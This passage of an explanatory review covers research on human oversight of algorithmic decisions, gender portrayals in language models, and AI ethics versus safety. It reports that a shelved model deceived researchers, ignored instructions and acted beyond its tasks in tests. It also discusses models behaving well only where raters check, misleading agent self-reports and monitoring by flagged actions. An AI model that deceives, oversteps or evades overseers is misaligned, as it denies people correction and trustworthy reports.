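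De-Arteaga told Gallaga that the explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The paper is a little more qualified. It reports that one kind of explanation did narrow the gap in errors, but errors moved from one group to the other and people became no better at spotting them.

The experiment isolates the effect of the highlighted words much better than the Allegheny study could, but its participants were not recruiters and their answers had no real consequences. Different explanations may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which participants saw explanations designed to draw attention to racial bias in the model's recommendations. They made significantly fairer decisions on several measures, though the researchers could not say why.

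### The dispute over human oversight

Many governments now treat a human decision-maker as a safeguard against bad algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

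Green argues that the assumption behind all three contradicts most research, which has found that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which increases detention. Green acknowledges the finding that Allegheny staff overrode many errors, but points to other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

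Green's second objection, which would matter even if people sometimes catch errors, is that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty tool acceptable to the public and shift the blame for its mistakes to frontline staff. Allegheny County has defended its tool by pointing to workers' willingness to use their discretion. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should explain in writing why it is appropriate, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval.

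In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that adding a person does not simply cancel out an algorithm's weaknesses, because the combination creates new problems. They therefore think lawmakers should specify what the person is there to do, such as correct errors or take responsibility, and regulate the whole system. They take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide.

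In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home, but only after they had discussed the case and formed a view. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome.

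The caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view and dismissed those in the middle of the range as uninformative. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away by saying, for example, that it put too much weight on a family's past or could not take account of a recent divorce. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did not use the current report, but others came from misunderstanding what data the tool used. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

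This complicates the case for discretion, because people who can reject bad advice can also reject good advice. But Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so they could not tell whether the caseworkers or the scores were right more often. The recordings also came from one county soon after the tool's introduction.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial, gives better evidence on outcomes and favours De-Arteaga's position. It covered 4,681 cases in which child protection teams either could or could not consult a similar score. Teams could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated the same share of families overall and did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children.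 Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the tool drew their attention to information it did not contain, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

The trial shows that a tool can help people who keep their discretion. The researchers could not test the algorithm alone, because letting it decide was legally and practically impossible. They estimate that people with the tool would probably do better than the algorithm alone on both child safety and equity. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the racial results are less certain.

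### The conditions for useful discretion

The Allegheny papers do not answer Green directly, but they contain the basis of a reply: discretion can protect people from an algorithm's errors when the decision-makers have the means to recognise a bad recommendation and the power to reject it. De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several features of the hotline that probably helped:

- **Information:** workers heard about the call and could open the original records, which remained correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. They also had time to read them.
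- **Training:** many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score.
- **Authority:** workers could contradict the tool, although for the highest removal scores they needed a supervisor's agreement.

These are informed conjectures based on the analysis and conversations with county staff. The researchers could not vary the conditions to see which mattered, so they called for controlled experiments. They were also unsure whether explanations would have helped, since showing the tool's inputs might have exposed the glitch or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

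The other studies partly fit this account. Participants in the professor-or-teacher experiment had full authority to override the model, but they had no professional training and saw only the text the model had used. Their overrides did not improve accuracy. The teams in the randomised trial had both authority and extra information, and Grimon and Mills think deciding as a group may also have helped.

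Douglas County fits less well, because its caseworkers had professional experience, access to records and the final say, but the scores barely affected their decisions. They had received three hours of training on the tool, and some still did not know which data it used. This suggests that people also need to understand what a score leaves out. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly propose that designers help people reason about which information a model has and lacks.

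Experience may be the hardest condition to maintain, because child welfare agencies have high staff turnover. De-Arteaga and her co-authors asked whether workers who joined after the tool arrived would use it as carefully as those they had studied. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, because the scores are often informative, and Cheng and Chouldechova also found that senior workers were far more likely to screen in a call. Still, the researchers advise agencies to find ways to preserve what their experienced workers know.

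## Language models and the debate between AI ethics and AI safety

The systems discussed so far score or classify cases. A large language model produces text, so it can also do harm through how it portrays people. De-Arteaga co-wrote two papers on such portrayals in 2025.

### More women, described differently

Studies of older language models found that the models associated most occupations with men, or at least the occupations that men dominate. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) tested three later models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used two prompts for each of 63 occupations. For doctors, these were "Generate a persona of a doctor" and "Describe a doctor as if you are writing a biography". Neither prompt mentioned gender, and the researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns and titles in the text.

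On average, all three models described more women than men, and a larger share of women than in US labour statistics for the same jobs. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 did so more than GPT-3.5. In many occupations where most workers are women, the models described women 90–100% of the time. In the paper's first version, Mickel and colleagues noted an exception for manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter, where the share of women had barely changed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 described no non-binary people.

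The researchers suspect that developers intervened to make women appear more often. They could not confirm this because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini. The comparison with older models is also inexact, since earlier studies usually mentioned gender in their prompts.

To compare how the models described women and men, the researchers also asked explicitly for biographies of a woman or a man in each job. They collected the words that distinguished these requested women (*W*) from the requested men (*M*). They then took the words typical of women, or of men, in the texts where nobody had asked for a gender, and scored each set *S*:

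Δ = *d*(*S*, *W*) − *d*(*S*, *M*)

Here *d* is the average distance in meaning between each word in *S* and the closest word in the other set. A negative score means that *S* is closer to the words for requested women. The women's words were closer to *W* and the men's to *M* in every occupation and model that produced enough of both to compare. If the models had assigned a gender at random to otherwise similar biographies, women and men would have had about the same score. The researchers had removed pronouns first, so "she" and "he" do not explain the result. This pattern was stronger on average in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5.

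Words such as "empathy", "yoga", "inspire" and "advocate" were more typical of women's biographies, and "sports" and "basketball" of men's. Several of the women's words are compliments, but Mickel and colleagues argue, drawing on sociology, that constantly describing women as inspiring credits their success to individual effort and hides the barriers they face. They did not test how readers respond to such biographies, so this argument has weaker support than the finding that the descriptions differ. They sorted the distinguishing words into 1,500 clusters, of which only 30 both leaned clearly towards one gender and recurred in at least three occupations for every model. The first version also reported one reversed stereotype, with words about family more typical of men.

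The two findings matter more in combination. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of engineers and describes half of the women in stereotyped terms. If the number of women rises from 20 to 60, the number of stereotyped biographies rises from 10 to 30. A developer who counted only the women would see an improvement and miss this increase, much as an employer who checked only group averages would miss social norm bias. Mickel and colleagues add that this is not a reason to avoid debiasing.

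### Simulated opinions

Some organisations want to use language models in place of survey respondents, at least in pilot studies. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, propose three checks to run before paying for a large human survey. Their test case was fact-checking, where staff can't examine everything and may give priority to claims that could harm a particular group. Men and women may judge that harm differently, so the researchers wrote or collected 160 claims and asked models to rate them in the persona of a man or a woman.

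The check for logical consistency adds a request for a neutral or average opinion, which should lie between the two groups' opinions:

neutral = *q* × men + (1 − *q*) × women, with *q* between 0 and 1

If simulated men rate a claim's harm at 2 and simulated women rate it at 4, an average of 5 would require *q* = −0.5, so at least one of the three ratings must be wrong. The researchers tried four wordings of the neutral prompt on four divisive topics.

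The stability check repeats the same prompts after minor updates to a model. Neumann and colleagues ran it only on three versions of GPT-3.5, released between June 2023 and January 2024. Between the first two versions, simulated men's ratings of the harm in claims about Black Americans rose by about two points. Even ratings of harmless statements such as "A circle is round" moved by up to half a point. A company tracking opinion over time could mistake the effect of a software update for a change in public attitudes.

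The last check compares the answers with what the organisation has good reason to expect. For example, men and women should agree about circles, but surveys suggest they differ over claims about abortion.

| Model | Neutral view consistent | Stable after updates | No gender gap on plain facts | Gender gap on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 16 combinations | Failed | Failed | Passed |
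| GPT-4 | Not reported | Not tested | Passed | Failed |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 16 | Not tested | Passed | Failed |
| Mistral Large | 0 of 16 | Not tested | Passed | Failed |
| Titan Text Premier | 3 of 16 | Not tested | Failed | Passed |

No model passed every test it was given. The abortion test was lenient, because any significant gap between women's and men's ratings counted as a pass. Compared with a small sample of human ratings, Titan, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large all understated how much more concerned women were than men about these claims. GPT-3.5 tended to make the opposite error, producing false disagreements on topics such as entertainment and the weather.

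Neumann and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have been giving an "implicit refusal", answering the question but showing no disagreement between the sexes. They warn that a safeguard against stereotypes could cause this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise reports that the later stages of training can flatten a model's portrayal of social groups. Biographies of doctors should probably differ less by gender than they did, while simulated opinions about abortion should differ more, so a developer can't fix both by increasing or reducing gender differences everywhere.

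Newer models have replaced all of those in the two papers, so the pass marks and percentages describe old systems. OpenAI alone released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Anyone can repeat the checks on a current model, but a pass would only justify a proper comparison with people.

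### "Sobriety and specificity"

In a 2022 interview with AIhub, De-Arteaga said the field's biggest challenge was a lack of "sobriety and specificity" about what its technologies do. She traced many myths in the general media to exaggerations by AI researchers and companies.

She attributed this to people confusing what they hoped to achieve with what they achieved. She compared this with medicine, where researchers may set out to cure cancer but do not announce a cure when the resulting drug does something much narrower. She thought the field of AI had not developed clear guidelines for making that distinction.

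Language models have become far more capable since De-Arteaga spoke, but her complaint does not depend on the models being weak, because a model can be very good at many tasks and still be a poor substitute for a survey of women. Simulated opinions illustrate the problem well because models rarely refuse to answer and their answers sound reasonable, so it is easy to claim more for them than anyone has tested.

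### Dangers in the model and dangers in its use

People often divide research on AI's harms into two camps. AI ethics mostly concerns harms to people, such as discrimination, from systems already in use. AI safety is more often about what increasingly capable systems might do, including whether people could lose control of them. Much of the safety research concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims people intend.

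A web search found no public statement by De-Arteaga on catastrophic risk, alignment or AI safety. Any comparison between her work and positions in the debate between AI ethics and AI safety is therefore someone else's interpretation, which she may not accept.

De-Arteaga's work is closest to that of researchers who stress the institutions around AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. They want many defences against its risks, with alignment as "only one part", and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis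 that did well in validation but failed in use, could have come from De-Arteaga's work.

The resemblance is limited because Kapoor and colleagues make a forecast about whole societies, whereas De-Arteaga studies particular decisions in particular organisations. Her finding that hotline workers could compensate for a faulty score is not evidence of how fast AI will change the economy. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make technology fit them. This criticism does not apply to De-Arteaga, since she designs new tools, but she is more willing than they are to conclude that some predictions should not be made at all.

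Alignment researchers often see the danger in the model's own behaviour. In a recent example, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing press reports, writes that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

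None of the six sources of bias in De-Arteaga's review describes this problem well. It appeared before any customer had used the model, and it was not a disparity between groups. An investigator who looked only at biased records and careless users would miss it. But tests of the model alone would not have shown that judges overrode recommendations more often for one group than another. The two approaches are designed to find different failures, but they can lead to the same decision. Following De-Arteaga's view that people should not deploy what they do not understand well enough to regulate would also sometimes keep a model off the market.

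### Human ratings are labels too

The two fields share a technical problem. Developers commonly refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly as follows:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

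The raters' choice is a label in the same sense as "was hired". It is also a proxy label, because developers want to know which answer is true, safe or useful, and the data only record which one somebody preferred. In a common version of the method, the scores *r* of answers A and B satisfy:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>)

Suppose that raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70 times out of 100. The reward model then fits the data best when it scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the next stage of training pushes the language model towards such answers. Adding more raters with the same weakness would make the estimate of this gap more precise without reducing the gap. De-Arteaga and her co-authors had studied this mechanism in smaller models, where additional biased labels made the problem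 worse.

In the first version of *More of the Same*, Mickel and colleagues write that crowd workers' viewpoints, biases and beliefs become embedded in the model, and they cite a 2023 paper by Casper and colleagues on the limits of training models on human feedback. Better labels would therefore help both AI ethics and AI safety. They might not be enough for alignment, since a model could learn to behave well only where raters can check its behavior.

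### When nobody is there to override

De-Arteaga's evidence on human discretion is harder to extend to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as running code or sending email. The tools she studied gave advice about one case at a time, and nothing happened until a person decided.

An agent may act before anyone has reviewed the action. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a careful review takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days. The company would more likely use software to flag suspicious actions and ask people to check only those.

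That arrangement would remove a protection the child welfare hotline had, where workers handled every call, whether or not the tool had marked it. A reviewer who sees only flagged actions can't correct the software when it fails to flag one. Some actions also can't be undone, so the authority to reject them is of little use once they have been taken.

Deception is another difference. Hotline workers could check a wrong score against the original records, but a reviewer who relies on an agent's own account of its work may have no independent record to consult if that account is misleading. De-Arteaga's studies did not examine people in that position.

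Her findings apply more directly where an agent must get a person's approval before a particular step, such as a large payment. The reviewer is then in much the same position as a hotline worker, and it matters again whether they have time, relevant experience and information that did not come from the agent. Requiring approval for every step would keep the reviewer in that position throughout the task, but it would sacrifice much of the speed that makes agents attractive.
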